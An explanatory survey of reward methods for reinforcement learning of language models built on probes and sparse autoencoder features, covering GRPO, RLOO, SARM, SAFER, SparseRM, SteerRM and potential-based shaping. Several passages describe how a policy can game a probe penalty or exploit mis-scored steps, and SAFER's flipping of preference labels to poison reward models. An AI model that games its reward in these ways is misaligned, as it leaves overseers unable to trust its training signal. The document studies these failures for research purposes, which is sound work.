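# Feature-based and sparse reward methods for reinforcement learning of language models

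## What a reward, a feature and a sparse signal are

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model answers a question, a scoring rule rates the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to make answers that score well more likely. The score is usually one number for the whole answer.

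Feature-based methods take that number, or the way credit is divided within the answer, from inside a neural network. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts, such as a claim being false. A small classifier can detect such a pattern and turn it into a reward. This is appealing largely because it takes little compute. A program can check a sum or run a test suite in moments, but there is no similarly quick program for checking a thousand-word biography.

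### From a sampled answer to an update

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, with weights $\theta$. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) describes question answering as a one-step problem in which the policy is given a question $x$, produces a response $y$ and receives a reward $R$. In mathematics and coding, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that checks an answer exactly and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. This single score for the finished answer is called an outcome reward.

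A reward can come from sources other than a verifier. For arithmetic, Chen and colleagues sample several answers to the same problem and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one, whether or not it is right. The reward can also come from a reading of a network's internal state.

The basic rule for turning rewards into changes of the weights is the policy gradient. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, give it for language models in this form:

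$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the answer $y$ more probable. The factor $R - b$ is the advantage. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage scales the step. The baseline $b$ estimates the expected reward. Subtracting it reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction, as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer it applies to. For a problem that the policy solves nine times in ten, a baseline of 0.9 gives a success an advantage of only 0.1 and a failure an advantage of −0.9.

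A language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the training loss given in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), a single advantage multiplies the whole sum, so an update that reinforces a correct solution also reinforces any pointless detour in it.

PPO, long the standard algorithm for this kind of training, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network of about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without one. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

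$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the square root of their average squared distance from $m$.

The full GRPO objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither term is used to compute the advantage.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues tested on language models, uses the group differently. Each rollout's baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts:

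$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Leaving out the rollout's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the answer it judges, which is the condition for an unbiased update.

Suppose the policy answers a problem four times and the verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the GRPO advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so any correct steps in the second and third answers also get −1. Under RLOO, the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other three, which is 1/3 for a correct answer and 2/3 for a wrong one, so the advantages are +2/3, −2/3, −2/3, +2/3.

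The two sets differ only by a constant factor here. The preprint *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean always gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The main difference is that GRPO also divides by $\sigma$. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, RLOO gives the one correct answer an advantage of +1 and GRPO gives it about +1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of GRPO, because questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right have a small standard deviation and so receive large advantages.

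If all four answers score 0, or all four score 1, every advantage is 0 and the group produces no update. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent and give their probability as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the question and $G$ is the group size. At a success rate of 5% and a group size of eight, about two groups in three are silent. Across Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent.

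A probe rarely gives two rollouts exactly the same score, so most of these groups would still contribute to training. But where the small differences between scores are noise, GRPO amplifies them. Suppose a probe scores four wrong answers 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, 0.005, and returns advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as if two answers were right and two were wrong. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages on the same scores are all smaller than 0.01 in magnitude.

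### Hidden states, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, often several thousand, for that token. This list is the hidden state, and its entries are activations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses "neuron" for a single entry. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. It may involve only one neuron, but more often it is a direction, which is a particular weighting across many neurons.

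A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations. In the linear version, which Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write as

$$g(z) = \langle z, v \rangle + b,$$

the probe multiplies each activation in the hidden state $z$ by a learned weight from $v$, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b$ (no relation to the baseline above). Take a toy hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0.5, −2) and a constant of 0. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the usual squashing function, the sigmoid, turns that into a probability of 0.62. One cheap way to find $v$ needs hardly any training: average the activations over examples with the concept, average them over examples without it, and subtract. The result is the difference-of-means direction.

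A linear probe scores one hidden state at a time. Many judgements concern a stretch of text, which an attention probe can score by learning how much weight to give each token. Suppose an answer contains a date that spans three tokens. The probe might give them weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and compute values of −1, 2 and 0.5 from their hidden states. The weighted sum is 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80 that the date is wrong. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built probes of this type to detect false claims in the answers of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and to reward the model for correcting them. Their detector uses sixteen such weightings in parallel, on activations from layers 20 and 30.

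A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Probes need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of a very large learned set. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a version with three parts. An encoder computes an activation strength for every feature. A sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original hidden state from what is left:

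$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

In these formulas, $x$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the list of feature strengths and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. If the encoder returns strengths of 0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0.7 and $K$ is 2, the decoder receives 0, 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable kind of content.

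Zhang and colleagues used an SAE with 16 times as many features as the hidden state has entries, and set $K$ to 3/64 of the number of entries. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers thus becomes 65,536 features, of which at most 192 (about 0.3%) are active. To name each feature, they showed the language model GPT-4o passages that had activated it and asked for a description. GPT-4o described feature 58353 as calculation and programming, and feature 60427 as ethical considerations such as privacy. These names are hypotheses, since they rest on a sample of passages and another model's summary of them.

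### AUROC and calibration

A common measure of a probe's quality in this literature is AUROC (some papers write AUC), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a probe for false claims scores two false claims 0.9 and 0.4, and two true claims 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four false-true pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. The false-claim detector of Prasad and colleagues reached 0.94 on held-out data.

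A probe is well calibrated if its scores match how often claims are false, so that about 70% of the claims it scores near 0.7 are false. A probe can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. For instance, halving all four scores in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.45.

Which of the two measures matters for training depends on how the score is used. Halving every reward leaves GRPO advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation also halves, but it halves RLOO advantages. Calibration becomes important when the score is compared or combined with something on another scale, such as a fixed threshold or a second reward. Both measures come from a fixed set of examples, and training moves the policy away from that set, so neither shows how well the probe will do on answers the policy produces after hundreds of updates.

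### Two meanings of "sparse"

A sparse reward arrives rarely, typically once at the end of an answer. *DeepSeekMath* notes that in language-model training usually only the last token receives a reward score. It also tests a dense reward, which gives a score at the end of every reasoning step. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. In a three-step answer with normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −2, tokens in the first step get an advantage of −0.5, those in the second −1.5 and those in the third −2, so the step that went wrong is penalised most.

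Features are sparse when only a few of many are active at once, as in an SAE, whatever the timing of the reward. A verifier's outcome reward is sparse only in timing and uses no features. A reward model that takes SAE features as input and gives one score per answer uses both sparse features and a sparse reward, while a linear probe that scores every token from the full hidden state uses neither.

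Prasad and colleagues use these terms more loosely. They call the success signal of verifiable tasks "sparse" and the signal from features "dense", yet their reward probes return a single number for each attempted repair. Their signal is denser in that this number is a graded probability, where a verifier would return 0 or 1, but it doesn't indicate which words produced the score.

Between a reward at the end and a reward at every step stands the notion of value. The value of a partial answer is the expected reward from that point on, as in the general definition that Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give for any sequential decision problem. With a single final reward of 0 or 1, it is simply the chance that the answer will turn out correct. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the change in value from one step to the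 next:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

where $s_t$ is the text up to step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, often 1. At the end of the answer the actual reward takes the place of the estimate. Suppose a half-finished proof has a 0.5 chance of success. A clever substitution lifts it to 0.8 (a TD error of +0.3), a slipped sign drops it to 0.2 (−0.6), and the final answer is wrong (−0.2). The three errors add up to −0.5, exactly the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.5. TD errors thus spread one late verdict over the steps that led to it, without changing the total.

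Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict value from the model's hidden states. They then discarded most of the inputs and found that the probes predicted about as well using under 1% of the neurons in a layer. The "sparse" in their title refers to this small set of neurons.

### The choices that distinguish the methods

Feature-based methods differ most visibly in what the signal is trained on. Prasad and colleagues used labels from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which looked claims up on the web. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of answers in which one was preferred, and Xu and colleagues used the correctness of the model's own finished answers. The labels determine what the reward can measure, so a signal trained on preferences rewards whatever the raters liked, including confident mistakes they missed.

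Fel and colleagues distinguish three models whose activations a probe can read: the current policy, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and a separate model that reads the generated text. The choice matters because an optimiser can lower a penalty either by making the policy write different answers or by changing the weights so that the same answer gets a different score. If the probe reads the current policy and the gradient flows through the probe's score, each update does both. Blocking that gradient removes the direct pressure on the score of a fixed answer, but the activations still drift as the weights change. Prasad and colleagues computed their training rewards from a frozen model, whose activations do not drift, though a policy could in principle still learn to write text that the probe scores wrongly.

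Methods also apply the signal at different places in the answer. Zhang and colleagues read a single hidden state at the final token, Prasad and colleagues score a short passage, and Xu and colleagues compute TD errors at paragraph breaks. A probe that runs on every token also needs a rule for combining its scores, and Fel and colleagues list the sum, the mean and the maximum. If 99 tokens of a 100-token answer score 0.1 on a probe for harmful content and one scores 0.9, the sum is 10.8, the mean is about 0.11 and the maximum is 0.9. When the combined score serves as a penalty, the policy can lower it without improving the answer. It can write a shorter answer under a sum, dilute a bad passage in a longer answer under a mean, or reduce only the worst token's score under a maximum.

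The last choice is how to combine the signal with other rewards. Fel and colleagues subtract the probe's penalty, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the ordinary task reward. With a small $\lambda$ the policy may break the rule whenever the gain in task reward exceeds the weighted penalty, and with a large one it may lose useful behaviour in avoiding the penalty. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by two ratings from the original model, for legibility and for staying on topic, so an unreadable answer gets a reward close to zero even if the probe scores it highly. Potential-based shaping, a scheme from older reinforcement learning, adds step-by-step changes in an estimate such as value to the final reward. A designer can also use the probe's score alone, but then no other reward limits over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure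 falls.

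## Reward models built from sparse autoencoder features

A probe needs a concept picked in advance, such as a false claim. Much of what makes an answer good has no such definition, so developers instead collect comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model is a language model trained to reproduce those choices. Developers build one by replacing the output layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a scalar head, a list of weights that turns the last hidden state into a single number $r(x,y)$.

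The usual training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid (not the standard deviation, as it was for GRPO). The sigmoid converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

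The loss depends only on which answer won, not on why. The head is a weighted sum, so a researcher could list what each neuron contributed to a score, but the list would not explain the score because one neuron usually takes part in many features. The model may also be getting its training pairs right for bad reasons. The hard part of RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, pairs a correct answer in plain text with a wrong answer in richer formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six open reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs. The models picked the correct answer between 34% and 54% of the time, where guessing would get 50%.

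*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) was an early attempt to connect feedback with SAE features, using already trained policies. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained small language models on feedback they knew exactly, then tried to recover it from the activations. In one experiment, the reward was the summed sentiment of the words in a text, taken from a lexicon in which human raters had scored "great" at 3.1 and "bad" at −2.5. The researchers passed activations from the five layers that had changed most during training through SAEs, and trained a linear probe on the output to estimate each word's sentiment.

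The probes recovered the direction of the feedback much better than its size. They got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. But their rank correlation with the lexicon was between 0.02 and 0.09 across three models (1 would mean identical rankings), and only one correlation differed significantly from zero. On the coarser task of separating favoured from disfavoured text, accuracy was at least 99.8%. But a probe can tell toxic text from polite text whether or not feedback taught the model anything, so this accuracy is limited evidence that the probes recovered the feedback.

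### SARM: a score that is a sum over features

SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-Enhanced Reward Model) avoids the recovery problem by making the features part of the reward model. Zhang and colleagues published it at the AAAI conference in March 2026. They first train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million sequences of web text (about a billion tokens). They use only the hidden state at the final token of each sentence, on the theory that this state summarises the sentence while other states mostly represent single words.

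They then cut the language model off at that middle layer. The upper layers go, and so does the SAE's decoder. The encoder stays, with a linear head on top of it, and the whole stack trains on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. During this stage the encoder is frozen, while the head and the language-model layers below the encoder both change. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

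where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the last token of the answer and $w_i$ is its learned weight. With at most 192 features active, a score has at most 192 terms, each attached to a feature that someone can try to name.

Three of the features that Zhang and colleagues list carry the labels "guidance and support", "ethical considerations" and "harmful actions and advice". Multiplied by 1,000 and rounded, their learned weights are 0.4, 0.7 and −0.9. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and an answer that explains how, with a word of caution, activates the three features at strengths of 3, 1 and 1 (these strengths are invented). The score is

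$$0.4 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 1 = 1.0$$

Suppose also that a refusal, which doesn't activate the harm feature, scores 0.8. The Bradley-Terry probability that the explanation is preferred to the refusal is then 0.55. A developer who wants the refusal to rank higher can double the harm weight to −1.8, which lowers the explanation's score to 0.1 and the probability to 0.33. This edit requires no retraining and doesn't change the score of any answer that doesn't activate the feature.

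On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements, the version of SARM built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, a 27-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2 scored 72.5, and Skywork-Llama-8B scored 71.8. SARM leads the Skywork model by 1.8 points. This is the closest comparison, since the Skywork model has a similar origin and comes from the group that released SARM's preference data. The ranking varies a lot by category. On factuality, for example, SARM scored 68.5 and GPT-4.1 scored 82.9. Two smaller versions of SARM, built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama, scored 62.5 and 64.2 overall, below all twelve baselines.

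Zhang and colleagues also replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. Pretraining therefore helps, but unevenly, since nearly half of the drop comes from Ties, one of the six categories, which tests questions with several equally good answers. Sparsity seems to have little effect on the score. On the smaller Llama, anything from 48 to 240 active features gave a score between 62.0 and 62.9. The comparisons don't include a plain scalar head on the same half-depth model, which would have been the most direct test of how much the SAE raises or lowers the score.

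To test editing, Zhang and colleagues took the single feature most strongly associated with preferred answers in the safety part of RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored RewardBench 2. Scores of the preferred answers to safety questions rose, and the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. The rise was inevitable wherever the feature was active, because a larger positive weight in a linear head raises the score of every such answer. The result is more informative about the other answers, where the feature was mostly inactive, but it doesn't establish that the feature's label is right. The test also did not measure whether the edited model judged pairs more accurately.

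Nobody trained a policy on SARM's reward. The abstract claims "superior alignment performance", but the evidence is the RewardBench 2 score, which comes from a fixed set of answers. Training a policy on the reward would favor any text that activates the positively weighted features, and SARM reads those features only at the last token. It is unknown whether a good closing sentence would be enough to raise the reward.

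### SAFER: using features to inspect the preference data

A reward model inherits its reasons from its comparisons, so features can also help to find the comparisons that matter. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a preprint from a group that overlaps with SARM's, trained ordinary reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the hidden states of those reward models, and scored each feature by how differently it fires on chosen and rejected answers:

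$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the total activation of feature $i$ over all chosen answers, $h_i^-$ is its total over all rejected answers, and $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ across features. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. The constant prevents a feature that fired only twice, both times on chosen answers, from getting a perfect score.

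GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that got the top rating. Features with positive $s_i$ count as safe and those with negative $s_i$ as unsafe. For each comparison, they scored both answers by safe activation minus unsafe activation per token, then subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. A high result means the chosen answer looks much safer than the rejected one.

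To test the score, Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, so that the unsafe answer became the preferred one, and trained new reward models on the poisoned data. Flipping 0.5% of the pairs, roughly 500, lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's safety score on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2) from 92.3 to 83.1. The table gives the results with 5% flipped.

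| How the researchers picked the 5% to flip | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By SAFER's feature score | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The reward gap also picks out influential pairs, but flipping those harms ordinary chat at least as much as safety, whereas flipping the pairs chosen by the feature score harms only safety. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rank the pairs directly worked much less well. After 5% of the pairs were flipped, safety was still 91.9, while chat had dropped to 76.8. These results are good evidence that the 32 features together isolate something specific to safety in this dataset.

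The evidence for cleaning is weaker. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2 in the small model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. But flipping 0.5% of labels at random also raised the small model's safety score, to 93.2, although any effect should have been harmful. Chance differences between training runs therefore seem to be about one point, and the gains from cleaning are less than two points.

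The removed pairs may also not all be errors. One pair, which scores −2.28, is plainly mislabelled, since the preferred answer explains how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. Another pair scores lower, at −3.94, but there the user asks how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, and the rater preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. In a third, the user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the rejected answer is again a refusal. Comparisons like the last two teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals, and cleaning by the feature score would tend to discard them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that heavier removal discards informative boundary cases. They retrained only reward models, so the effect on a policy is unknown here too.

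### SparseRM and SteerRM

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does train a policy, although the reward model plays a limited part in that training. The method selects the 128 SAE features that were active more often on preferred answers than on rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. It uses the features' decoder directions and ignores their activation strengths. Taking the dot product of the hidden state with each direction gives 256 numbers, which a small network turns into a score. The language model stays fixed while the reward model is trained, so training adjusts less than 1% as many parameters as training a conventional reward model would.

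This design is somewhat less transparent than SARM because the small network has a hidden layer of 512 units, so the score is no longer a sum with one term per feature. The choice of features also doesn't affect accuracy much. On three test sets for safety and truthfulness, the selected directions reached 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6%, while randomly chosen directions reached 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. A head on the full hidden state was equally or slightly more accurate on all three.

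Liu and colleagues trained the policy with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The policy wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and the pair was discarded if the reward model scored the "incorrect" answer higher. The reward therefore only filtered the training pairs and did not scale updates as it would in GRPO. On a safety test with Gemma 2 9B, the policy scored 78.1% without a filter, 78.7% with a filter based on the full hidden state and 79.9% with SparseRM. Liu and colleagues argue that the sparse directions generalize better to text the policy generates, which differs from the reward model's training data. That may be true, but with 1,000 test examples the sampling error on each figure is about 1.3 points, and each figure is the best of five rounds.

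SteerRM turns off SAE features in a trained reward model. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in two versions, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They picked the ten features that differed most strongly and consistently between the versions, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Across the six models, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points. On the easy part, where the correct answer tends to have better formatting, it fell by 5.1 points. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point, as one would expect if relying on formatting had helped the models about as often as it misled them.

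Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method without an SAE. They averaged the difference in hidden states between formatted and plain answers and subtracted the full difference at every layer they edited. For the Skywork model, accuracy rose from 47% to 82% on hard pairs but fell from 89% to 21% on easy pairs, so the bias had reversed. A smaller correction might have worked better. Still, the comparison is the best evidence in these papers that separating hidden states into sparse features makes an edit more precise.

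### Whether the labels explain the score

A sum of 192 terms explains a score only if the terms are labeled correctly. In SARM, GPT-4o labels each feature using only passages in which the feature is active, so a label that is too broad goes unnoticed. Marks and colleagues describe a stricter check from earlier work on neurons, in which a language model predicts from the label alone how strongly the feature will fire on given tokens, and the researcher compares the predictions with the real activations. Neither SARM nor SAFER reports such a test.

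The published examples give some reason for caution about feature labels. For the SARM feature labelled "ethical considerations", one of the three passages shown is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A sentence about making code reusable appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". In SteerRM, a feature that fires on the double asterisks marking bold text got the automatic label "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", so a developer looking for a formatting bias would probably have skipped it.

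Two of the three passages for "calculations and programming" end with "the answer is" and a boxed result, so the feature could be responding to mathematics or to the end of a solution. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, a preprint by Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. They sorted pieces of reasoning from GRPO training into high-reward and low-reward groups and trained an SAE on the activations. The features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none), but they mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. A generic SAE that had never seen the sorted data scored 0.01. They conclude that the 0.79 came from fitting that particular dataset. SARM's SAE was trained on web text instead, but SARM's head learned its weights from finished answers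 and reads their last token, so it could also confuse completeness with quality.

In SAFER, a feature's label can contradict its sign. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, fires more on chosen answers and so counts as safe, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Feature 11702 counts as unsafe, although its label describes an emphasis on avoiding harm and promoting respect. In one example for this feature, the user wants tips for a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected answer is a refusal. This suggests that the feature may well respond to cautious language, which the raters disliked when it was out of place.

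The rating scale could not have caught this, because its top score covers anything "strongly safety-related", with both unsafe content and refusals given as examples. A high score therefore shows that a feature concerns safety, but not whether it promotes safe or unsafe behavior. Human raters gave the same score as GPT-4o for more than 80% of 500 random features, but this only measures agreement on how closely each feature relates to safety.

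Few experiments test whether a feature's label predicts its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues took one feature, which GPT-4o had linked to refusing harmful requests, and multiplied its activation by five while the reward model was scoring. This raised the scores of the chosen answers by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. SAFER uses ordinary reward models, with further layers above the edited feature, so this result doesn't follow from the reward formula the way it would in SARM. However, the test covered only one feature and 40 pairs. Earlier, Marks and colleagues switched off the features that GPT-4 judged relevant to the sentiment task in their three policies. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one policy, fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third.

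Removing the same feature can also affect reward models differently. Sun and colleagues took the formatting features they had found in the Skywork model and switched them off in a reward model from the Tulu 3 family, which has the same Llama base. Accuracy rose from 34% to 62% on hard pairs but fell from 92% to 54% on easy pairs, and the overall average dropped by 6.5 points. When they chose the ten features using the Tulu model itself, the average rose by 1.6 points. Even an accurate label for what activates a feature can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

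### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs a hidden state perfectly, and the part it misses may affect the reward. Sun and colleagues measured this effect by replacing hidden states with their reconstructions, without switching any feature off. In the first ten layers, this shifted the reward by between 0.65 and 1.14 points. If only one answer of an evenly matched pair moved by a full point, its Bradley-Terry probability of winning would go from 50% to 73%. In practice both answers shift and part of the error cancels, which fits the loss of only one point of accuracy on pairs with equal formatting. Beyond the first ten layers, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude. The SAEs came from the base Llama model, and Sun and colleagues suspect that reward training had changed the upper layers too much for these SAEs to reconstruct them well. They restricted their edits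 to the early layers, where formatting is easy to find. More abstract reasons for a preference are more likely to be represented in the upper layers, where these SAEs are unreliable.

SARM drops the decoder and computes the reward from the features alone, so there is no reconstruction error at scoring time, and anything the encoder misses cannot affect the reward. However, training can change what the features mean. The layers below the frozen encoder keep changing, and the Bradley-Terry loss pushes them to activate whichever features help predict the preferred answer, with no penalty if those features stop describing the hidden state. A feature that once represented ethical language could come to represent some other sign of a good answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the SAE would still reconstruct the trained model's hidden states, but they label the features after this training,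 so the labels at least describe the finished model.

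## Assigning credit to tokens and steps

SARM and similar reward models give one score to a finished answer. Several newer methods score tokens or steps separately. Most of them keep the verifier's outcome reward and add a second signal to it. What the policy learns then depends on both what the second signal measures and where it is added.

### How a signal enters the advantage

With an outcome reward alone, every token in rollout $i$ gets the same advantage, $R_i - b$. Adding a feature score $f_i$ for the whole answer changes that number, but every token still shares it:

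$$A_{i,t} = (R_i + \lambda f_i) - b$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the feature score and $b$ is now the baseline for the combined reward. A token-level method computes a score $f_{i,s}$ at each position $s$ and usually credits a token, as in *DeepSeekMath*, with the scores from its own position onwards:

$$A_{i,t} = (R_i - b) + \lambda \sum_{s \ge t} f_{i,s}$$

For example, a wrong answer might have three steps with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.9, an outcome advantage of −0.5, and $\lambda = 1$. If the method averages the scores into one number (−0.1) and ignores the change in baseline, every token gets an advantage of −0.6. If it sums the scores from each step onwards, the steps get −0.8, −1.0 and −1.4. If it gives each step only its own score, they get −0.3, −0.1 and −1.4. The second step has the highest score, but summing gives it a lower advantage than the first step because its sum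 leaves out the first step's 0.2.

Summing makes sense if early steps cause later errors, but it also accumulates errors in the scores themselves. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE that avoids the sum for this reason, and because a policy can exploit steps with falsely high scores. PURE gives the worst step's score to that step and all earlier ones, and later steps get nothing from the step scores. In the example, the worst step comes last, so all three steps would get −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4.

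### Potential-based shaping

Adding a reward at every step can change which answers earn the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it doesn't. Their result concerns rewards that are differences in a potential $\Phi$, a number attached to each state:

$$F(s_{t-1}, s_t) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. A natural potential is the state's estimated value, which makes the step credits TD errors. Suppose this estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after the first step and falls to 0.3 after the second, and the third step ends in a wrong answer. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of 0 at the end, the credits are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.3. They add up to −0.5, which is again the outcome minus the starting estimate. If the third step had reached the right answer, its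 credit would have been 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 and the total +0.5. The total is therefore 1 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, the same difference as without shaping.

The totals come out this way because every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, leaving $R - \Phi(s_0)$. Since $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, shaping changes the total for every answer to a prompt by the same amount and preserves their ranking, even if the estimates are bad. If the estimator had returned 0.9 after both the first and the second step, the credits would have been +0.4, 0 and −0.9. The blame would move to the last step, but the total would still be −0.5, so the policy gains nothing overall by inflating the estimates.

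The guarantee holds only if the potential depends solely on the state, the same function scores both ends of a step, and the discount $\gamma$ in the formula matches the one used in training. The potential must also be zero at the end of the answer, because otherwise the answer's total reward includes its final potential. A wrong answer that ends with a potential of 0.9 would then receive almost as much reward as the verifier gives a correct one. Rescaling the credits within each answer, or discarding small ones, also stops the terms from cancelling. Ng and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward of another form may change the best policy.

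Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that a training run will find that policy, or find it sooner. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows this equivalence for learners that store Q-values, which are estimates of the reward to expect from each action in each state. Shaping has the same effect on such a learner's updates as adding the potential to its initial Q-values, so it supplies an initial guess without changing the goal.

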